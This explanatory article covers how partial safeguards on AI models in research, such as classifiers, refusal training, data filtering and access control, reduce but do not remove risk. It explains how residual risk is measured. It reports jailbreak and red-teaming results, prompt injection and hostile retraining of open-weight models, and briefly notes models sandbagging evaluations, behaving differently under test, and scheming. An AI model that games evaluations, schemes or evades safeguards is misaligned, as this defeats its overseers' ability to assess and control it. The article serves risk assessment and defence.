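# Partial safeguards in AI research and how the remaining risk is measured, justified and reported

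## Safeguards, risk and the research use of AI

A safeguard on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a technical or organisational measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. Developers put safeguards on the models they offer to the public and, often in a different form, on models in research use. Research use means using AI to study, train or test models, or to do science, under conditions that differ from public use. The people responsible for a safeguard in research usually defend it on the grounds that it lowers a risk, and seldom claim that it removes the risk. The risk that remains is called the residual risk.

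### Hazard, harm and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from product safety and is older than modern AI. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for committees that draft technical standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether the harm can be avoided or limited.

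Suppose a language model has learned enough virology to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. That ability is the hazard, and the harm would be illness and death if the pathogen were released. The risk depends on who can use the model, how likely one of them is to try and succeed, whether health authorities could catch an outbreak early, and how many people would fall ill if they did not. The same model therefore poses a different risk on a closed research server than on a public website, although the hazard is identical.

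A safeguard can act at any of these points. ISO/IEC use the term "risk reduction measure", and their examples include protective devices, training, supervision and the organisation of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines a safeguard more narrowly, as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The wider definition suits research better, because a laboratory relies on its rules and staff as well as its software.

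### The main kinds of safeguard

Seven kinds of safeguard matter most for research. Nearly all of them appear in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a catalogue of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

- Filtering training data: developers remove dangerous material, such as detailed accounts of weapons development, before a model can learn from it.
- Refusal training: developers train a model to decline harmful requests, using human feedback and examples of requests that it ought to turn down.
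- Classifiers: separate models screen inputs or outputs and flag or block the dangerous ones.
- Monitoring: people or software watch how users behave, or what a model writes while it reasons, and step in when they find signs of misuse or malfunction.
- Containment, which engineers often call sandboxing: the people running a model restrict what it can reach during training or testing, for example by cutting off the internet.
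- Access control: the developer decides who may use a model and which of its capabilities they get, through identity checks, tiers of access or a staged release.
- Licences: the terms of a release legally bind whoever downloads a model or dataset to certain uses.

Filtering and refusal training change the model. Classifiers, monitoring, containment and access control restrict what goes in, what comes out or who is present, without changing the model. A licence changes only what a user may lawfully do. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, also counts testing models before deployment as an intervention. Developers use the results to set release conditions and design the other safeguards, so a dangerous experiment on a model can be part of the protection.

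In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that no combination of these measures is perfectly reliable. They rate filters on inputs and outputs as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but such filters need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. In one type of attack, prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. According to developers' own figures, the share of these attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but was still relatively high at the end of that period. There is much less evidence from everyday use, and developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

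Companies nonetheless rely on these measures for serious decisions. Several released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Three research settings

Researchers use AI in three settings, which differ in who holds the model and therefore who can still intervene when something goes wrong.

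In the first, a developer tests its own model. It holds the weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), the servers and the logs, and it may decide to test a version that no longer refuses. OpenAI did something close to this with gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released for anyone to download in August 2025. Because a hostile user who has the weights can retrain a model to drop its refusals, OpenAI trained versions of the models adversarially, much as such a user might, and measured what they could do. This required creating versions that were less safe than the ones it meant to publish. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that in its own tests these versions stayed below its "High" capability thresholds, at which a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm.

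Outside researchers with special access work differently, because the model stays on the developer's servers. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, biologists at vetted institutions use a less restricted version of the company's models. They get more detailed answers to dual-use questions, whose answers serve both medicine and weapon-making. The models still block output associated with weaponisation, and OpenAI watches for abuse. OpenAI says it offers this access because its standard safeguards get in the way of some researchers with beneficial aims. In April 2026 it also launched GPT‑Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) described a preview for select enterprise customers with legitimate research and strong security controls. By 11 September the model was available to eligible organisations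 worldwide, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

When a developer releases a model under licence, users get their own copy of it. For example, anyone can download the weights, data and code of BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience project, but the licence restricts what they may do with them. A research-only licence works in the same way but permits only research. After the release, the developer has little besides the licence to rely on, because it cannot monitor how people use the model on their own computers, make them install corrections or recall the copies. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored elsewhere.

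### Why research often needs the hazard present

Product engineers prefer to eliminate hazards through design. ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because even well-designed guards can fail, people sometimes bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. Researchers who study dangerous AI capabilities often can't eliminate the hazard, because it is what they are studying.

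Measurement is the clearest case. If a model refuses every question about weapons, the tester learns that the refusals held for those questions but almost nothing about what the model knows. That knowledge matters a great deal if the refusals later fail, or if someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues therefore note that evaluating dangerous capabilities might require testers to prompt a model to do dangerous things, such as certain tasks involved in weapons development.

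Testers can replace a dangerous task with a safer one, which reduces the hazard of the test but usually makes the result less informative. A multiple-choice examination in virology, for example, is far less hazardous than having a model work through a laboratory task. But models can often find the right option by a shortcut, which inflates the score, and a good score is weak evidence that the model could guide a person through the work. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, models have sometimes performed below their real ability during an evaluation, which is known as sandbagging.

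Work on defences faces the same difficulty. Testing whether a safeguard withstands attack requires attacking it. In red-teaming, people or models try to defeat a safeguard to expose its weaknesses. Fixing those weaknesses also requires attacks. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks that make a model misbehave, then train the model to handle them properly. One recent project crowdsourced over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Such a collection helps defenders but would also help attackers, so keeping it creates a new risk that its holder has to manage.

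Safeguards designed for the public can also obstruct this work. A developer that closes accounts showing signs of malicious use may shut out safety researchers, whose tests can look much like actual misuse. These concerns do not apply to all research. An astronomer who uses a model to sort images of galaxies does not need a version that answers questions about pathogens.

### Why elimination is rarely on offer

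ISO/IEC assume that all products and systems include hazards and therefore carry some residual risk. In AI, part of that risk comes from attackers, who study a safeguard, find a weakness and share it. The developer then trains against that weakness, and the attackers look for another. Bengio and colleagues call this a "cat and mouse" game and find that attackers consistently develop new attacks that succeed against the most advanced models. A safeguard can therefore become weaker without changing, because people have had longer to work on it. The result of a red-team exercise reflects the attacks known at the time.

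Dual-use knowledge also limits how much risk developers can remove by filtering training data. Data on biological sequences and pathogens let a model help with vaccines and the understanding of disease, but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. In cybersecurity, some of the knowledge that helps defenders also helps attackers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all such material from training data would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Removal might not be enough, since a model can combine harmless-looking information into a capability its developers tried to leave out, and users can supply the missing knowledge themselves.

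Filtering training data is still worth doing. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which removing harmful examples prevented hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also have removed some beneficial capabilities. Filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. This is a problem for a biology laboratory that wants a model to keep nearly all of a domain and lose only a small part of it.

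Tests cover only a sample of the situations a model will meet, and that sample can be misleading. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals. Some models also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. The risk may still be high when a red team finds nothing, particularly if the team had little time or limited access. Aviation and nuclear engineers often work to numerical reliability targets, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

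A developer can sometimes remove a hazard completely but will lose the benefit that came with it. Deciding not to train a model ensures that nobody can use it to help build a weapon. Removing an AI agent's network connection prevents it from posting to the internet, but also from doing any task that needs internet access.

### Safeguards that depend on people

AI systems are socio-technical systems: each is a technology together with the people, rules and organisations that determine how it works in practice. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide, now under revision, from the American standards institute NIST, attributes the risks and benefits of AI to a system's technical features combined with how people use it, who operates it and its social context.

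The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require an applicant organisation to vouch for its own internal controls. These include measures against insider misuse, such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. The organisation must also agree to tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

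The access review is meant to limit the model to people who need it, but it works only if somebody checks the list of accounts, notices that a researcher left the institute in March, and closes that account. Otherwise the login keeps working, and OpenAI's systems still treat the person using it as an approved user at an approved institution. The classifiers run as before and the code is unchanged, but more people can now reach the hazard than the safeguard allows for. OpenAI can suspend an organisation's access when it learns of such a lapse, but unless the account is used conspicuously, OpenAI will probably learn of it only if the organisation's own staff notice and report it.

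## What it means to reduce a risk without eliminating it

Closing old accounts makes it less likely that an outsider will reach a restricted biology model, but an approved user might still share a password. ISO/IEC defines residual risk as the risk that remains after such measures. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguard is applied, and the difference between the two is how much the safeguards have reduced the risk.

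Developers usually have to estimate the inherent risk, since they seldom run a system with no safeguards. The estimate depends on which safeguards they treat as part of the model. If they include refusal training, the inherent risk is lower, and a classifier added later has less risk to remove. A claim that the classifier halved the risk is therefore incomplete unless it says which safeguards the starting point included.

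NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, has almost the same definition, but refers to the risk remaining after "treatment". In general risk management, treatment includes steps that do not reduce harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, transferring a risk and accepting it. A laboratory that insures itself against a leak transfers some of the cost, but the leak remains as likely and as harmful. Ziosi and colleagues count only measures that make harm less likely or less severe, and claims about safeguards should also refer only to these.

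An estimate of residual risk also depends on whose measures it includes. Electropedia (2013), the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, separates the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user has added more. When a university has special access, the final risk depends on its account reviews as well as on the developer's classifiers.

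ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. By this definition, a system can be safe while some risk remains, or still unsafe after its risk has been greatly reduced. Because many people take "safe" to mean free of all risk, ISO/IEC advise standards writers to replace the word with a description of the objective wherever possible, such as "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Similarly, "a model that declines requests for help with growing pathogens" is more informative than "a safe model".

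### What residual risk is not

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper about autonomous robots, describes residual risk as the potential for harm that remains after people have taken appropriate measures. This is different from harm that has already happened, so a laboratory can carry a high residual risk for years without an accident. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records during a test, the loss is harm, and the residual risk was the possibility of such a loss while the safeguards were in place.

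The risk that remains is also different from uncertainty about its size. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low. Suppose experts put the chance of a serious leak somewhere between 0.1% and 5% a year, and further tests narrow the range to between 3% and 4%. The laboratory now knows more, but a leak is no less likely than before. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) separates the uncertainty of the people making an estimate from the natural variation in outcomes. Even someone who knew every probability exactly could not predict whether there would be no attacks next year or five.

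Sources disagree about whether residual risk includes risks that nobody has assessed. IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary, collects several definitions. One, from an ISO/IEC vocabulary for information security, notes that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. Another, from an association of oil and gas producers, covers only the assessed risk that remains. Two laboratories with identical systems could therefore use the same term for different amounts of risk. The wider definition describes AI risk more accurately, because researchers are still discovering what the systems can do. But nobody can estimate a risk they have not thought of, so any published figure leaves out part of what the wider definition includes.

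Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose the chance that someone carries out a certain attack this year is 2% if a model does not exist, 5% if people can use it without safeguards and 3% if they can use it with safeguards. The inherent risk is 5% and the residual risk is 3%. The safeguards remove two percentage points, but the model still adds one point to the 2% risk that would exist without it, and that point is its marginal risk. Developers sometimes cite a small marginal risk to justify a release, but the total risk can still be large. Murray and colleagues estimate the risk without the model from historical rates and incident reports. They point out that this works differently for loss of control over an AI system, because there is no comparable risk without AI.

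### Risk as a sum over scenarios

The usual way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each scenario in which harm could come about and add the results:

risk = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Here p is the probability of a scenario and s is the severity of the harm if it happens. The scenarios come from a threat model, which is a stated account of who or what could cause which harm, and how. The calculated risk leaves out any scenario missing from the threat model, even if that scenario adds a lot to the real risk.

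For misuse that can happen many times a year, Murray and colleagues use four factors: the number of people who attempt it, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose ten people each attempt fraud 20 times a year with a model's help, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That makes 200 attempts, 20 successes and $1 million of damage in an average year. Cutting any one of the four factors by 90% would reduce the damage to $100,000.

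An attack often needs several steps to succeed. If it has three steps, and each works half the time once the previous one has worked, the whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. A safeguard that halves the chance of completing one step also halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds, to about 6%. A safeguard can therefore be useful even if it leaves most of the steps unaffected.

Different safeguards reduce different parts of a risk. Access control reduces the number of people who can try to misuse a system, and suspending accounts reduces how often they try. A classifier lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. All of these make harm less frequent. Containment can also make harm less severe, since an agent that misbehaves on an isolated network can damage only the machines there. Testing a robot in an empty hall reduces exposure, because fewer people are close enough to get hurt.

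A safeguard can also make harm easier to reverse or stop. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, can spread quickly and irreversibly (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares ways of releasing a model by their total benefits and harms. It counts the loss from being unable to recall a model as separate from ordinary misuse.

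Researchers do not always agree on which part of a risk a safeguard lowers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI researchers argue that systems are safe, lists limits on who can use a model as one way to reduce severity. In Murray and colleagues' terms, such limits reduce the number of attackers, but each successful attack might do as much damage as before.

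The statement that a safeguard "significantly limits" a risk is uninformative until its author says what the safeguard lowers and by how much. Murray and colleagues object to "significantly" because it makes predictions hard to prove wrong. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and it stays level, they can look for their mistake, but they could defend a prediction of a "significant" rise against almost any result. Developers nevertheless use the word in the thresholds they set for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework that defines a "High" capability as one that would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". The review finds minimal detail on how the developer determines probability and severity, and recommends an explicit estimate of both for each risk model.

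### Relative and absolute reduction

If a safeguard cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from 10% to 1%, the relative reduction is 90% and the absolute reduction is nine percentage points. Cutting the chance from 0.1% to 0.01% is also a 90% relative reduction, but only 0.09 points in absolute terms. Over 10,000 attempts, the first safeguard would prevent about 900 successes and the second about nine, but a developer could report either result simply as "90% fewer successful attacks."

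Feakins and colleagues give a real example of a similar size. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that a training method reduced scheming by a model from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims the developers did not intend. Feakins and colleagues treat the result as an argument for risk reduction, and suggest the developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Whether under 1% is low enough depends partly on how many opportunities the model gets to scheme.

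The same is true of attackers who can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the effect of a safeguard that lowers p from 10% to 1%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, without safeguard | Chance of at least one success, with safeguard | Average number of successes, without and with safeguard |
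|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 and 0.01 |
| 20 | about 88% | about 18% | 2 and 0.2 |
| 200 | nearly 100% | about 87% | 20 and 2 |

The safeguard cuts the average number of successes by 90%, however many attempts people make. This is the figure to use when each success does limited damage, as with fraudulent emails. If a single success is enough to cause the whole harm, as with the release of a dangerous pathogen, the chance of at least one success matters more. The safeguard lowers that chance a great deal over 20 attempts but only a little over 200.

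The safeguard raises the number of attempts an attacker needs for a better than even chance of success from seven to 69. The extra attempts are a serious obstacle if each one takes a week in a laboratory or puts the attacker's account at risk, but a minor one if software can make 69 attempts in a minute.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Attackers learn from their failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than the formula implies. The formula can also overestimate the risk. Suppose a classifier always misses the same one of 100 harmful questions and always catches the other 99. Its average failure rate is 1%, but someone who repeats a question it catches will never succeed, even after 200 attempts. A report that gives a failure rate therefore also needs to describe how the failures are distributed.

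### When the reduction is uneven, displaced or cancelled

Some safeguards stop novices but not experts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards on open-weight models, but highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of causing some harm with a model, and five experts each have a 20% chance. Each group would cause one harm on average. A safeguard that prevents 90% of the novices' successes and none of the experts' would reduce the average total from 2 to 1.1, or by 45%. A report that the safeguard cuts misuse by 90% would be true only of novices.

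Novices may still account for much of the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds, because experts can often achieve their aims without it. Commey assumes that well-resourced adversaries who cannot get a model will find an adequate substitute after about 1.05 years on average. On that assumption, about 85% of them would have one within two years, and withholding the model would still make a difference to only about 15%. A novice with no alternative would gain almost the full benefit of a release. Stopping only novices could therefore remove a large share of the marginal risk. This conclusion would fail if experts did far more damage per success, or if they had no comparable model available.

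A safeguard can also prevent many small harms without making a rare catastrophe less likely. Suppose a system causes 1,000 minor incidents a year at $1,000 each, and also has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. The minor incidents and the possible disaster each add $1 million to the expected yearly damage. If a filter prevents 90% of the minor incidents but doesn't change the chance of disaster, logged incidents fall by 90%, while expected damage falls by only 45%, from $2 million to $1.1 million.

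The expected damage also doesn't show how different these two risks are. An organisation can budget for a thousand small losses every year, but not for a disaster that would bankrupt it. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate a range of possible outcomes as well as an average. They combine experts' estimates in repeated simulations, so they can make statements such as "there is an X% chance of more than $Y in damage this year". Readers can then see whether a safeguard has made the worst years less likely or has only reduced the damage in ordinary years.

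Displacement happens when a safeguard leads misusers to switch to another system. That system may be nearly as capable. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, put open-weight models less than one year behind the leading closed models in capability. Suppose people successfully misuse a model 100 times a year, and a new safeguard blocks 80 of those attempts. If 60 of the 80 then succeed on a different model, the developer would measure an 80% fall in misuse of its own model, while total misuse has fallen by only 20%. If the other model is worse and only 30 succeed, total misuse falls by half. In both cases the developer could correctly say that its own system now causes less harm, but to say that total harm has fallen, it would need to find out what the people it turned away did next.

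Withholding a model can also delay defenders. Commey's baseline assumes that ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years on average to find a substitute, compared with 1.05 years for well-resourced adversaries. Under these assumptions, restriction would give the adversaries an advantage until defenders found a substitute. Commey does not conclude that open release is better, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses can outweigh this advantage. Each of the four release policies Commey compares, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, was best under some combination of assumptions.

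Wider use can cancel a safeguard's benefit. Suppose people make 20 harmful attempts a year on a restricted research model, and each has a 10% chance of success. The laboratory adds a safeguard that lowers the chance to 1%. Its managers are reassured and open the model to ten times as many people, who make 200 attempts a year. The chance of at least one success in a year was about 88% before and is about 87% afterwards, and the average number of successes is still two. If users also become careless because they trust the safeguard, the number of successes could rise. A report of harm per attempt would still show a 90% reduction.

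Whether the safeguard has failed in this case depends on why use expanded. If the laboratory would have opened the model anyway, the safeguard prevented, on average, 18 of the 20 successes that would otherwise have followed. If it opened the model only because of the safeguard, the risk is about the same as before, and the public has gained ten times as much research. That may be worthwhile, but the laboratory should then justify opening the model by the value of the research rather than by a reduction in risk.

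### Harm that nobody can undo

Critics can object that partly reducing the risk of an irreversible harm does not count as safety. After an ordinary accident, victims can often recover or receive compensation, and engineers can learn how to prevent the next one. None of this would be possible after a catastrophe that ended human civilisation. Van Lier and colleagues argue that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, whereas a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if people can contain and repair the damage. A society that keeps running a small risk of catastrophe will also probably suffer one eventually, because the probabilities accumulate. A 1% chance each year becomes a 63% chance over a century.

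Calculating risk as probability multiplied by severity can make partial risk reduction look worthless. Feakins and colleagues note that if deploying a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinite, so a safeguard that lowered the probability from 10% to one in a million would leave the calculated risk unchanged.

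This result shows a problem with using infinity in the formula, since almost anyone would rather face a one in a million chance of catastrophe than a 10% chance. When the harm is the same, comparing the probabilities is enough. Feakins and colleagues instead turn to ALARP, the rule that people should make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" and stop only when further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. But ALARP helps only if the assessor treats the severity as finite, however large, because no cost is out of proportion to an infinite loss.

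Reducing an annual chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance over a century from 63% to about 10%. The risk still accumulates, but people have much longer to find a way to remove it.

Delay is valuable for the same reason, provided that someone uses the time. Commey considers a policy in which selected defenders get a model before the public does. The policy gives them a head start only if they put protections in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute for the model. Suppose defenders need six months on average and adversaries need a year, with both times varying randomly as Commey assumes. A six-month window then gives defenders a head start about 52% of the time, and a one-year window about 63%. Even an unlimited window would not raise this above 67%, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. Extending the delay therefore helps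 less and less unless defenders also work faster.

The objection is still right about the word "safety", at least as ISO/IEC define it. A safeguard may prevent a catastrophe, but it does not make the system safe if the remaining risk is still intolerable. NIST's advice is compatible with this. It warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because organisations cannot prevent every failure and may waste scarce resources trying. But where the risk is unacceptable, for instance because it is catastrophic, NIST says development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risk sufficiently.

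## How the size of a partial reduction is measured

To judge whether a remaining risk is tolerable, a developer needs an estimate of its size. For safeguards against misuse, the estimate usually starts with a test in which people or software send a model harmful requests and count how many the safeguard blocks. Suppose a classifier blocks 95 out of 100. To estimate risk from that figure, the developer also needs to know how much work it takes to get past the classifier, because the five failures might be ones that anyone could produce or ones that only a specialist could produce after a week of work. The developer also needs to know how many people would try, how skilled and patient they are, and how likely someone who gets answers is to go on to cause harm. The answers may be wrong, and the person may lack the equipment or practical skill to use them.

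The evidence is strongest for the number of blocked requests, weaker for the effort an attack takes, and weakest for the number and abilities of the people who might misuse a model. A laboratory can count blocked requests in an afternoon and can measure effort by paying people to attack the system. It can't observe most of the people who might misuse a model, so it has to ask experts to estimate how many there are and what they could do.

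### Counting blocked requests

Some of the most detailed public results come from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a pair of classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They trained the classifiers on examples that another model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a domain. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers at many steps and can't check them, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be of little use.

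Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype safeguard on people. About 183 of the 405 invited participants took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report answered more than five. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical.

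Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and used software to test it on kinds of attack left out of its training. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless chemistry questions rose more noticeably, so a chemistry laboratory would see a larger increase in refusals than the average suggests.

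The two sets of numbers describe different systems, though they are easy to mistake for results about one. The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused almost half of all traffic, and the version that refused only slightly more than before had not faced that much human red teaming.

The share of blocked requests also depends on which attacks go into the test. On a sample of the red team's prompts, a model with refusal training but no classifiers gave harmful answers only 14% of the time, compared with 86% in the automated test. The automated test included only prompts that worked on an unrestricted model. The red team had often changed its questions so much to get past the classifiers that even an unrestricted model gave harmful answers only about 16% of the time. Adding both classifiers reduced the rate on the red team's prompts from 14% to 0.5%. The relative reduction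 was roughly 95% in both tests, but the absolute reduction was 13.5 percentage points on the red team's prompts and more than 81 in the automated test.

Anthropic's researchers later found weaknesses in the 2025 design and replaced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs by how often red-teamers found a "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Red-teamers found 13 in about 695,000 queries to a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. They found one in about 198,000 queries to the new system, after an estimated 1,736 hours, so the rate per query was 73% lower. In the new system, a detector that uses very little computing power screens every conversation by reading the model's internal activity. It sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger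 classifier. As a result, the new system uses 3.5% of the computing power that the rebuilt 2025 classifiers needed.

The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker than the 73% reduction makes it seem, because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the older rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up between three and four on average. If each query were an independent trial and the new system were no better, one or none would still turn up about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement in false refusals therefore came from something other than the new design.

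### Measuring the effort to defeat a safeguard

An attacker who fails can try again, so the time an attack takes is often more informative than the share of requests blocked. The best-known figures come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's own experts attacked two leading models released six months apart. They needed about 10 minutes to defeat the older model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the newer one's, about 40 times as long. They had also defeated the safeguards of every other system they had tested.

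The improvement was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute describes one model that took about five hours to defeat for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Open-weight models also took little time to defeat. The institute found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much the developer invests in defence. A laboratory therefore can't assume that the newest model has the strongest safeguards, or that a result for biology also applies to cybersecurity.

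Later tests show the same spread. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measured effort in money, estimating what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimated costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than 100.

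Hours and dollars are easier to relate to an attacker's resources than a percentage is, but they measure the time and money needed to find an attack for the first time. Once somebody publishes it, others may be able to use it in minutes. Tools can also reduce both. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. However, the institute's figures come from specialists, and it expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

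Getting past a safeguard doesn't guarantee useful help. The institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the answer may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use. Some attacks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on a Claude model, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A developer that counts every evasion as full access will overestimate the risk, although Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

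### Removing knowledge from training data

For open-weight models, developers need a different measure of effort, because anyone who has the weights can switch off a classifier. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the source of the tenfold improvement that Bengio and colleagues cite, tests whether filtering dangerous biology out of the training data makes a model harder to misuse even when the attacker has the weights. The researchers trained models on filtered data and then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training, as an attacker would.

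The University of Oxford (2025), some of whose researchers took part in the study, reports that the filtered models resisted training on up to 25,000 papers about subjects such as virology and bioweapons. This attack ran for 10,000 training steps and more than 300 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. EleutherAI, the research group behind the models, reports in its summary *Deep Ignorance* that the filter also removed a significant amount of harmless data, but the models kept most of their performance.

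The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a web search. The result also applies only to attacks up to the size the researchers tested. An attacker who used more training or better data might still succeed.

Data filtering seems less durable in models that learn from biological sequences instead of text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, by researchers at the AI company Scale, found that further training could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against further training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering these models slows or deters adversaries but does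 not block them outright, because they can retrain an open-weight model whenever the missing data is public. Developers of these models can therefore claim that filtering provides some delay, but not the resistance that researchers measured in language models.

### From effort to expected harm

A developer that knows its safeguards take seven hours to defeat still doesn't know how much harm they prevent. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose calculating this with an uplift model. Uplift is how much a system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. They apply the model to a hypothetical developer and chatbot as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The attackers in their example are novices with less than $30,000 each, and an attempt is defined as spending more than two weeks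 trying to cause large-scale harm.

The model compares expected harm per year in three situations: no chatbot, a chatbot without safeguards, and a chatbot with safeguards. The same formula applies to all three:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. The chance that an attempt succeeds after time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attempts. The three situations differ only in p(t).

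Safeguards lower p(t) by using up the attacker's time. Suppose a novice needs answers to r requests to reach a certain point, and would make Q requests a day on a chatbot without safeguards. Getting there takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them. The model assumes that the novice has the same chance of success at the later date as at the earlier one:

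p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

The final output is the marginal risk, in deaths or money per year. It is the expected harm with the safeguarded chatbot minus the expected harm with no chatbot.

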